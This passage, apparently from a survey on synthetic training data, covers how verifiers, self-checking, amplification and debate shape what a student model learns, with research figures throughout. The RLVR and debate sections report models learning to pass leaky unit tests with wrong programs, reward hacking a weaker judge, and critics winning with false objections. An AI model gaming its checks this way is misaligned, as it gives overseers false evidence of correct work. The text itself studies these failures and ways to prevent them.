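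The table also applies only if the teacher gets each question right at least some of the time. If it always gets a question wrong, selection cannot produce a right answer, and more attempts can make things worse. Suppose a developer lets the teacher make ten attempts at each question and keeps one that a checker accepts. If the teacher never gets a question right, a checker that passes 10% of wrong answers at random will accept at least one of the ten about 65% of the time. Wrong answers to the hardest questions then enter the training data with the checker's approval, and anyone who sees only that approval can't tell that they are wrong.

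### How good the checker has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out a break-even error rate for a teacher answering yes-or-no questions. If the checker passes a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones, the break-even rate is 1/(1 + ψ/φ). With unlimited data, the student learns the true rule if the teacher's error rate is below break-even, and the exact opposite if it is above. The teacher is below break-even when more than half of the kept labels are right. For the better checker in the example, the break-even rate is 90%. For the worse one it is 60%, which is exactly the teacher's error rate, so the student could learn the true rule or its opposite.

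The theorem's result is favorable to imperfect checkers, but Yi and colleagues object that it assumes the teacher's errors are random label noise. If the teacher and checker share a misconception, the errors that pass the check will follow a pattern, and the student may learn that pattern even when most of the data is correct.

Feng and colleagues also trained a small network to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space), using 200,000 correct examples. Its single best guess was within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. When it kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time. The network often couldn't pick out the accurate candidate, though, and the one it rated most probable was that close only 19.2% of the time.

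They then had this network label up to ten million new matrices and trained fresh students from scratch. Without a check, even the student trained on ten million examples did worse than its teacher, which had 50 times fewer. When a perfect checker kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled. The teacher had produced every label the student saw, so the gain came from removing the inaccurate ones.

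A model that is better at a task isn't necessarily better at checking synthetic data for it. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write summaries of news articles, then selected some of them for training. Llama-3, fine-tuned for the task, wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but selecting the summaries it rated most probable worked no better than choosing at random. Llama-2's own selection worked better. The researchers think Llama-2 favoured summaries that were easy to learn from, and it had also chosen from many more articles than it was originally trained on. Selecting by similarity to human-written summaries worked best. A student trained on an eighth of the synthetic summaries, chosen this way, outperformed one trained on the full set of human summaries, although those human summaries had guided the choice.

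### When a model checks its own work

A developer without an outside check can ask the model to grade its own answers. This is worth trying if recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this difference with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers a model approves minus the accuracy of all its answers. In the worked example, the gap would be 46 percentage points with the better checker and 10 with the worse.

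The real gaps were much smaller. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from each model and had the same model judge them. On factual questions, Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 14% and 41% correctly, and the gap was always below one point. On 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% and gained 17 points by filtering. The smaller models gained nothing, which is surprising because checking a finished sudoku takes only a few simple comparisons. The researchers suspect that pretraining data contains many checked mathematics problems but few checked sudokus.

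Repeating the procedure soon stopped helping. On grade-school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of every size. The chance of finding a right answer among many attempts also fell, perhaps because the models rejected correct answers that were rare. We would expect this from the lower half of the table. A model that judges its own work tends to approve the same wrong answers every time, so once the other wrong answers have gone, further judging doesn't help. Sharpening, which uses no check at all, similarly reduces the variety of answers.

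*The Future of Facts* (2026) qualifies the result for factual questions. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models could generally tell whether a stated fact was right before they could produce it, but with enough training the gap between the two abilities closed. Factual self-checking may therefore help with facts a model has seen only a few times, but do little for those it knows well or has never seen.

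Davidson and colleagues then replaced an answer with a new one. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but when asked to check answers, they confirmed both the old and the new one. Their training data had included no statement that the old answer was wrong. If a developer used such a model to check another model's work, it would accept outdated answers.

### Training on checked solutions

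Mathematics and programming problems often allow a more reliable check than the model's own judgment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes a method called STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning, a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those. More recent systems do something similar continuously, using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

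These methods rely on checks of very different strength.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Wrong work it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Known final answer | The answer matches the key | Bad reasoning that ends in the right place |
| Unit tests | The program works on the cases tested | A program that fails on other cases |
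| Model judge | The judge approves | Anything the judge is mistaken about |

Unit tests run a program on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose a leap-year program is tested on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes all three tests, but it would fail on a year like 1900. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites Rajan's audit of two public collections of coding tasks, which found that the tests for between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The paper stresses that such errors persist because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. These errors belong in the lower half of the table of repeated rounds.

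*Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a model can learn to exploit a checker's systematic errors, but not its random ones. Suppose a model initially solves 50 of 100 coding tasks and passes the tests on five others with wrong programs. After training, it might solve 45 and pass the tests on 40 others with wrong programs. The pass rate would rise from 55% to 85% while the number of correct programs fell from 50 to 45. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out the conditions under which this happens and showed that in general nobody can detect it from the information available during training. Their remedy is to audit some answers in another way and feed the results back into training. In the example, testing 20 randomly chosen passing programs more thoroughly would almost certainly reveal the problem, since nearly half of the passing programs are wrong.

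Checking outputs against known final answers has the opposite weakness. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it ignores the reasoning. If a teacher writes that 2000 is a leap year because every fourth year is, the answer matches the key. A student trained on that explanation may learn the wrong rule and wrongly conclude that 1900 was also a leap year. *Checking the Checkers* notes that accepting such a solution counts as a checking error only if the developer wanted valid reasoning as well as the right answer.

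How often this happens depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a teacher reasons soundly on 40 of 100 problems and guesses on the other 60. With yes-or-no questions, 30 guesses will be right by luck, so 43% of the kept solutions contain unsound reasoning. With five choices, the figure is 23%. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a guess is almost never right. In each case, all the kept solutions have correct final answers, so measuring their accuracy doesn't show how many contain unsound reasoning.

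Answer keys can also reject good work, such as a correct answer in an unexpected format. This wastes data and rewards the model for learning the format. Two of Song and colleagues' models improved by more than self-checking could explain, because training had taught them to present their answers as the test required.

Model judges are the most widely applicable check and the weakest. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make similar mistakes to their own, which suggests that a judge from another developer is better, but Llama-3's failure with the news summaries shows that this may not be enough. Combining methods of self-checking can help a little. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, three methods had gaps of between 2.1 and 2.5 points on mathematics, and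 keeping only answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7. Where no better check exists, researchers have proposed making the judge's job easier by having models debate or break a question into parts.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that reads proofs in a formal language and accepts one only if every step follows from the assumptions by fixed rules. It applies the same rules to a proof from a famous mathematician as to one from a model that has failed 999 times. If it accepts the model's thousandth attempt, that proof is as good as any other, and anyone with a computer can run the checker again. This is the clearest case of an answer that can be trusted without relying on the teacher that produced it.

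The checker can't verify that the formal statement says what people wanted to prove. Suppose the every-fourth-year teacher also writes the definitions, and defines a leap year as any year divisible by four. It can then give a valid proof that 1900 is a leap year, and the checker will accept it. The inherited error is now in the definition instead of the reasoning, and a person has to find it. That is usually much easier than checking a long proof, because definitions and statements are short.

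Each accepted proof in a student's training data is certain, given the assumptions, but the student's own proofs may still contain mistakes, so someone has to run the checker on those too. This is easy to miss when a developer advertises a model as trained on verified data. Checking the answers also provides no information about traits of the teacher that the check doesn't test for.

### Does the checker know?

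Yi and colleagues give a mathematical reason to regard a checker as a second teacher. They studied a model that estimates some unknown quantities, generates data from its estimates, discards whatever a checker rejects, and retrains on the rest. The checker judges the data using its own estimate of the right values, but outputs only yes or no. They proved that with enough data in later rounds, the model's estimates converge to the checker's. A stricter checker makes them converge faster but doesn't change the values they converge to.

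Suppose the true value is 100 and the checker's estimate is 110. A model that starts at 130 improves as it approaches 110, and its error falls from 30 to 10. A model that starts at 105 gets worse, and its error rises from 5 to 10. A model that starts at 80 improves until it reaches 100, then gets worse as it continues toward 110. A developer who stopped after a few rounds would correctly report success in the first and third cases, but the improvement in the third wouldn't last if training continued.

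The researchers saw part of this pattern in a model that draws handwritten digits. It began with only 500 real images, then trained for 40 rounds on its own drawings, keeping the 10% in each round that a checker rated most realistic. The distance between its drawings and real images, on a standard measure, fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on all 60,000 real images. The checker had trained on those 60,000 images, so the model was learning about them indirectly, through the checker's choices. With checkers trained on fewer real images, the model stopped improving early or began to get worse.

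In these cases the checker supplies information it already has. An answer key shows this more plainly, since it contains the right answer before the teacher starts. The teacher may contribute a new way of reaching that answer, but the evidence that the answer is right comes from whoever compiled the key. A model judge is more like a second witness, because its approval adds support only to the extent that its evidence is separate from the teacher's, as with the speaker and hearer in Jäger and Shackel's calculation.

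A proof checker doesn't fit this description, because a user couldn't learn from the checker alone whether the theorem is true. The checker also couldn't have found the proof, and the teacher model couldn't reliably distinguish its one valid proof from its 999 failures. Neither had the warrant that the accepted proof has. If the checker and the teacher model both count as speakers, this is a better example for the generation view than the creationist teacher, whose pupils relied on evidence that was complete before the lesson began.

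A defender of transmission could answer, as Burge did, that the knowledge lies in the chain as a whole. The logicians who designed the rules knew they were sound, the programmers implemented them correctly, and the theorem already followed from the assumptions. This version of the transmission view survives, with the gain coming from the checker's rules and the teacher's computation. But nobody in the chain knew the theorem, or had any evidence for it in particular, until the proof passed the check. Knowing how to recognise a proof is different from knowing what it establishes, and a checker can be built with only the first kind of knowledge.

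## Amplification: copying a teacher that has been given help

Few questions have answers that can be checked automatically, the way a proof checker checks a proof. A city choosing between two transit system designs can ask an expert, but one expert may not be able to consider everything that matters, and finding out which design works better takes years. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a model on such questions without an answer key. The expert gets help from copies of the model, and the model learns to match what the expert can do with that help.

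### Splitting a question and copying the answer

Each round has four steps:

1. A person receives a question and writes a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the current model answers it. The person reads the answer and writes the next subquestion, and so on.
3. The person combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model to give the combined answer directly, without splitting the question.

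The improved model then supplies the copies for the next round. At the start, the model answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions that need no help, and the model learns those. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by leaving the easy parts to copies of the model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering questions with access to a model M. Training makes M imitate Amp(M), which improves as M does.

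All this assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small and the method inefficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the result.

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five artificial tasks. In one, the model sees a list that sends each of 64 items to another item, and has to say which item it reaches from a given start after as many as 63 moves. To find the item 40 moves away, one can ask which item is 20 moves away, and then which is 20 moves from that one. A single move takes one lookup, and lookups always returned the right answer. Another task was to find the length of the shortest route between two points in a network.

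A short program took the person's place, and a second model learned to imitate it, so the researchers had to consult the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. Ordinary training on true answers took tens of millions of examples. The amplified models learned almost as quickly as models trained on true answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The researchers had chosen tasks that a program could split, and they acknowledged that the results therefore did not show whether people can split up interesting real questions.

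### AlphaZero and the rules of the game

A similar loop had already worked in board games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then uses the network to explore possible continuations, mostly the promising ones, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, so the next search starts from a better network.

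For example, the network might give a 60% probability to capturing a pawn and 5% to a quiet rook move. The search finds that the capture loses the queen three moves later and selects the rook move instead. After training on enough examples like this, the network gives the rook move a higher probability than the capture in similar positions, without searching. The search is the helped teacher, and the network is the student.

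Christiano and colleagues point out that AlphaZero differs from their own method mainly in having an external objective. The rules settle who won, and training corrects the network's estimates against the result. If the network overrates positions with an exposed king, the search will overrate them too and steer towards them, but the program will then lose games the network had rated as wins. Iterated amplification has no such result to learn from. What counts as a good answer depends on how the person splits questions and combines the subanswers, and if the person does this badly, the model learns to do it badly too.

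Even AlphaZero's check, the result of a game, has a limit. AlphaZero plays against a copy of itself, so a weakness that neither side knows how to exploit may remain.

### How small mistakes add up

If a person splits a question into 20 parts and each subanswer has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is about 67% (0.98^20). How much harm a mistake does depends on the question. In the list task, one wrong move usually ruins the final answer, but a slightly wrong cost estimate may not change which transit design is better.

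The person could have three copies answer every part and take the majority answer, or have a checker correct the wrong subanswers it catches. The table gives the share of combined answers that still contain a mistake. In the last column, half of the wrong subanswers come from mistakes that all the copies and the checker share.

| How the person gets each subanswer | All mistakes independent | Half of the mistakes shared |
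|---|---|---|
| One copy answers | 33% | 33% |
| Three copies vote | 2% | 19% |
| One copy answers, and a checker catches nine in ten of the mistakes it doesn't share | 4% | 20% |

More copies would hardly improve the last column. Even with unlimited copies, 1% of the subanswers would still be wrong, and about 18% of the combined answers would contain a mistake. This is a serious problem for amplification because the helpers are all copies of one model and so share its misconceptions.

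A check that doesn't rely on the copies can do better. In the shortest-route task, the program asks a copy for the first stop on the way from x to y, then looks up whether x has a direct connection to that stop. If there is no such connection, the program returns a question mark instead of an answer. This catches an invented connection even if every copy reports it, but it can't show that the stop lies on the shortest route.

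### What the copying step loses

Mistakes can also enter when the model learns to imitate the helped teacher. Christiano and colleagues measured the two kinds of accuracy loss separately in the list task. On questions of a given length, the model was always less accurate than the helped teacher it was copying. On questions about twice as long, the helped teacher was slightly less accurate than the model had been on the shorter ones, because each of its answers relied on several correct answers from the model.

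A simple example shows how the losses interact. In it, the model fails to reproduce 1% of the helped teacher's right answers at each length and never corrects a wrong one. Questions about two moves need only lookups, so the helped teacher gets them all right and the model gets 99%. For four moves, the helped teacher needs two right answers from the model, so it scores 98%, and the model that copies it scores 97%. At 64 moves, the helped teacher scores 54% and the model 53%.

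At that length, copying lowers the score by less than one percentage point, but every mistake in the example began as a copying mistake, and the splitting multiplied them. If copying lost 0.1% each time instead of 1%, the model would still score 94% at 64 moves. The models in the real experiment must have copied very accurately, since they ended up nearly as good as models trained on true answers.

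Christiano and colleagues attribute the model's lower accuracy to its training, in which it learns to imitate the helped teacher. But imitation doesn't always make a student less accurate than its teacher. Like the student of the leap-year teacher that slipped at random, a student of a helped teacher could become more accurate than its teacher if the mistakes in the combined answers were scattered. It would still inherit any mistakes that came from a bad way of splitting the question.

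### Debate as help for a judge

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives the person a different kind of help. Two models argue about an answer, and the person only has to decide which one is right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and a second model, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes a step that uses a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge can settle the dispute by checking the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

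The original argument for debate was a mathematical version of this. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited computing power can reach correct verdicts on problems far too hard for it to solve, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. If an argument rests on 20 claims, each of those on 20 more, and each of those on another 20, there are 8,000 claims at the bottom. The debaters follow a single path down, so the judge examines only one of those 8,000 claims.

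This also changes how errors add up. A judge who gets 2% of narrow claims wrong will get about 2% of verdicts wrong, however many claims the argument contains. Someone who has to combine 20 such answers will make at least one mistake about a third of the time. But the judge's error rate stays this low only if the honest debater can lead the judge to a claim that is false.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

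An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. A dishonest opponent can exploit this by splitting an easy question into very hard claims. If an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is flawed, a critic who has to guess will find the flaw 0.1% of the time. The rest of the time, the judge sees the critic attack a sound step and fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and credit it to work by Beth Barnes in 2020, where such arguments came up in practice although no one had set out to study them.

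One earlier remedy required the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but the debate no longer serves its purpose of skipping most of the detail.

The 2025 proposal changes the critic's job. The prover, Alice, splits her argument into claims. The estimator, Bob, gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give fairly low probabilities to many of her claims. She can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable, so Bob wins.

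The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps is very sensitive to small doubts. If the probability that each step is correct drops from 100% to 99.9%, there could always be one wrong step, in which case the argument would always fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the claims should have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if a program passes many overlapping tests, none of them decisive, the results form a stable argument that it works.

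They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computation, even if the argument is unstable. The first version of the main theorem defined stability in a way that caused an error, which the July 2026 version corrects. The guarantee assumes that the judge answers the final narrow questions correctly, so it does not protect against the judge's own misconceptions.

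### What judges do with a debate

Experiments with debate have had mixed results, which depend a good deal on what the judge can see. In 2023 and 2024, Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and others had debaters argue about a text that the judge couldn't read, and debate improved the judges' accuracy. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others gave the judge the same information as the debaters and found much weaker effects. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting useful passages from the hidden text. If so, part of the improvement came from judges receiving information the debaters already had, rather than from getting better at telling good arguments from bad.

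In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people without hiding a text from them. Across five experiments, 507 participants judged claims about little-known technologies, such as whether a market for supersonic passenger flights ever existed. About half started with the right general belief about the topic and half with the wrong one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims in three turns of at most 100 words each.

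| Judge | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People voting in groups, weighted | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The gain for individual people is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A model trained on such verdicts would learn from very noisy labels. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Most of the other model judges didn't benefit comparably, and larger groups of model judges did not significantly improve on the group's initial accuracy.

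Carro and colleagues also let model judges discuss a case. When the judges were copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The effect reversed in groups of different models. Copies that discuss a case can therefore all end up agreeing on a wrong answer, and the user loses the warning that their disagreement would have given.

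Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at why a critic helps some model judges and not others. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings, the judge did better with the critic than with the proposer alone, mainly because it approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

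In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just repeated what the critic had said. One of these judges was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. It had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues describe such judges as treating the critic's words as testimony to summarise instead of claims to verify. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the results don't show which matters more.

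Further rounds of argument barely changed the verdicts. A single independent criticism gave the judge nearly all the benefit of a full debate and took much less work.

### Training a stronger model with a debating critic

A judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do badly once a model trains to win its approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this in a setting close to weak-to-strong training. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged a stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge never saw the answer key, and its approval was the stronger model's reward.

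When the stronger model trained alone against the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept, which researchers call reward hacking. In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic, earning reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. The critic made it harder to get wrong solutions approved, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

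Peak accuracy was 74.7% for the model trained with debate, 72.6% for the one trained without it and 77.3% for one trained with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues report that debate gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 45%, measuring the gap from the model trained without debate to the one trained with the answer key. PGR is usually measured from the weak teacher's own accuracy, as Burns and colleagues do. The weak teacher here is the judge, which solved 66.7% of the problems itself, so the usual PGR would be about 56% without debate and 76% with it.

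Those figures come from the point in training when accuracy was highest, and finding that point required the true answers. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop, so the more useful result is that accuracy no longer fell after that point. Kenton and colleagues also found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit, but that another round of debate could compensate. This doesn't contradict Elasky and colleagues, who measured how extra rounds affected single verdicts, not training.

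The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to at most 150 words, although they note that a short criticism sometimes can't explain a real flaw. They think training with debate probably leads to this kind of exploitation by default. In a similar experiment by Wells and others in 2026, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections.

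### Is judging easier than doing?

Debate and amplification both rely on people or models recognising good work that they couldn't have produced. Elasky and colleagues found some evidence that models can do this. Their stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they judged whether a solution was correct. A model that approved every solution from a copy of itself would be right only as often as it solves the problems, so the gap reflects some ability to recognise mistakes. But the same gap appeared in the two pairings where debate failed, so a critic may be better at judging than at solving and still not help the judge.

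*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge research proposals, which don't have a definite answer as programming problems do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

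The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is only weak evidence that it did better than chance.

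The human figure is also an estimate. It assumes that a different researcher scores each proposal in a pair, which makes agreement harder. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Fable 5's figure rose to 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues think models comparing two answers to the same question give too much weight to how closely each one addresses it.

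A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might well help both. But a developer who wants a model to choose between thousands of proposals would be tempted to use this kind of quick judgement, which was barely better than guessing in this study.

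Before the discussions, agreement between the researchers was only 53%, hardly more than chance. After the discussions, it rose to 68% for the preferences they held with strong confidence, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in score. They measured agreement between researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, so the increase isn't just due to people persuading their partners. In some cases, a researcher had misread a proposal and corrected the mistake.

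But judges can agree without being accurate. If two judges are each right about 87% of pairs, and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 77% of pairs. Two judges who are each independently wrong about 87% of pairs will agree just as often. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeeded. A model that matched the researchers perfectly would have learned what experienced people in the field prefer in 2026, including any preferences that later turn out to be mistaken.

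Anthropic has cited this difficulty as a reason to automate a different kind of safety research first. Its automated researchers worked on failures that a benchmark can measure, so that fixes could be checked with a test instead of a fallible person's judgment.

### When splitting a question adds warrant

In the list task, splitting a question creates new justification for the answer. Forty moves are the same as 20 moves followed by 20 more, and each single move comes from a lookup that is always right. If every step is correct, the combined answer must be correct too, even if nobody knew it beforehand. A mathematician can prove a new theorem from familiar premises in the same way. The justification comes from the lookups, the splitting rule and the computation, and it would disappear if the lookups were unreliable.

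Christiano and colleagues suggest dividing a question about transit into parts such as usefulness, cost and risk. One copy of a model might report that a tram line will relieve crowded roads, another that fares will cover its running costs, and a third that the line will attract new businesses. If the model has inherited a tendency to overestimate how many people will use a tram, all three conclusions rest on the same mistake. Someone who reads only the conclusions will not see that mistake and will count three reasons where there is at most one.

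The same division can help if some parts lead to new evidence. Christiano and colleagues' outline includes measuring how many people use the existing system and finding comparable projects to estimate construction costs. A copy that looks up what a similar line cost, or how many passengers it carried, brings in facts that can correct the model's estimate. Division can also help without new facts, by combining information the model already has but wouldn't otherwise have combined. For this to work, the separate pieces must be right, and agreement between the model and its copies is no evidence that they are.

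Other parts of the question concern values, such as how much noise is acceptable in return for shorter journeys. A person can make these judgements more consistent by taking them one at a time, but can't look up whether they weighed the values correctly. A model trained on the result will learn that person's priorities along with the facts.

Copying then removes most of the ways to tell these cases apart. The helped teacher leaves a record of every subquestion and subanswer, so a reader can see that three conclusions depend on one passenger forecast. The student trains only on the original question and the final answer, and may reach that answer in a completely different way. A user who doubts the answer can ask a person to split the question again and read the new record, but copies of the student will now answer the parts.

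## Whether honesty, fairness, robustness and privacy carry over

A student can match its teacher's answers and still deserve more or less trust than the teacher. Sharpening, for example, can make a model more accurate but also overconfident.

Greater accuracy can also make a model less fair by demographic parity, a common measure that requires a model to pick people from different groups at the same rate. Suppose the correct rule for predicting who has a high income picks 30% of men and 10% of women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A teacher that follows the rule but errs at random on one person in five picks 38% of men and 26% of women, a gap of only 12 points. A student that averages out these errors is right every time, and its gap is back to 20 points. A developer who had chosen demographic parity as the standard would have to count this as a loss, even though the student has only stopped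 making mistakes.

### Four properties and three ways of training

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four such properties by having a weaker model label data for a stronger one. Both models came from the open Pythia family, and the teacher had 14 million parameters while the student had 410 million. The researchers ran the test with neither model trained for the property in question, then with only the teacher trained for it, then with both.

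| Property and test | Neither trained for it | Only the teacher | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness: gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn over $50,000 | Student no better than teacher | No better | Better |
| Robustness to unfamiliar style: judging the sentiment of reworded text, some of it in Shakespearean English | Better | Better | Better |
| Robustness to attack: six language tasks with text altered to mislead the model, for example by typos | Better | No better | Better |
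| Privacy: how much of an email the model reproduces when given the beginning | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The two gains in robustness that appeared without special training surprised the researchers. They probably came from the student's pretraining, since a larger model is likely to handle odd wording better regardless of where its training labels come from.

Even when the student was no better than its teacher, the labels passed on some of the teacher's gains in robustness and fairness. Training the teacher to resist attacks raised its accuracy on altered text from 71% to 78%. Its student also improved but no longer overtook it. Similarly, a fairer teacher produced a fairer student, but not one fairer than the teacher.

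When both models had the special training, students overtook their teachers on everything except privacy. For fairness and resistance to attack, accuracy fell by at most 1.5%. However, none of the three arrangements pairs an ordinary teacher with a specially trained student, so the improvement might come entirely from the student's special training rather than the teacher's.

These are also very small models. The main trends held when Pawelczyk and colleagues used a student with 6.9 billion parameters, although they couldn't run the privacy test at that size. But when they used a teacher with 70 million parameters, students no longer beat it at resisting attacks, even when both had special training. A result that depends on a very weak teacher may not hold for the models developers use today.

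### Why privacy is different

The privacy test used emails from the energy company Enron. Without privacy training, the teacher reproduced 18% of the tested content and the student 45%. Training only the teacher for privacy lowered its rate to 14%, but the student's rate only fell to 44%. Training both for privacy lowered the student's rate to 26%, still above the teacher's 14%.

The teacher and student had trained on different emails, and the researchers tested each model on its own training emails. Privacy training limits the influence of each example and adds random noise, so that removing any one email would barely change the finished model. Training the teacher this way protects only the teacher's emails. The student also has almost 30 times as many parameters, and larger models tend to memorise more. Even a model of the student's size trained on true labels was no more private than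 the small teacher.

So the comparison doesn't show whether a student reveals private data its teacher memorised. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) examined that question in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, using the more usual arrangement of a large teacher and a small student. They distilled a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model into one with 1.4 billion parameters, using a million web texts the teacher had already trained on. They counted a text as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens of it, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

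The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the texts and the student 0.07%. A model of the student's size trained on the same texts without a teacher had memorised 0.17%. The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the model trained without a teacher hadn't, and the student memorised only 18 of them. When the student learned from text the teacher had written instead of from the teacher's probabilities, it memorised 50 of them.

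Real text supplies only one correct next token at each position, so training on it pushes a model to memorise tokens it can't predict. Borkar and colleagues think that soft labels let a small student keep its predictions uncertain where it can't match its teacher's confidence. A student can therefore be more private than its teacher, but the comparison suggests that developers who can get only text from a closed model run a somewhat higher risk of inheriting what it memorised.

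### Students that never receive a capability

Developers sometimes want a model to lack an ability, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing the ability, but a little fine-tuning usually brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a newly initialized student trained on such a model's outputs resists relearning the ability much better than its teacher does.

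Researchers trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A student with random starting parameters, trained to match the same English-only teacher, learned Korean about as slowly as that teacher did. The two students gave nearly the same answers before fine-tuning, so testing those answers wouldn't have revealed that one would learn Korean faster.

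A developer who already had the English-only model wouldn't need to unlearn anything, so the researchers also used the bilingual model as the teacher, after suppressing its Korean with a standard unlearning method. A fresh student trained on this teacher's outputs learned Korean much more slowly than the teacher relearned it. The teacher's parameters still held much of what it needed for Korean, but its outputs didn't show this, so the student didn't learn it. As with the student that knew nothing about main roads when estimating rents, the benefit comes from what the student fails to learn. This assumes the outputs carry no trace of the suppressed ability, which isn't always true of other traits.

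The method has several conditions and costs:

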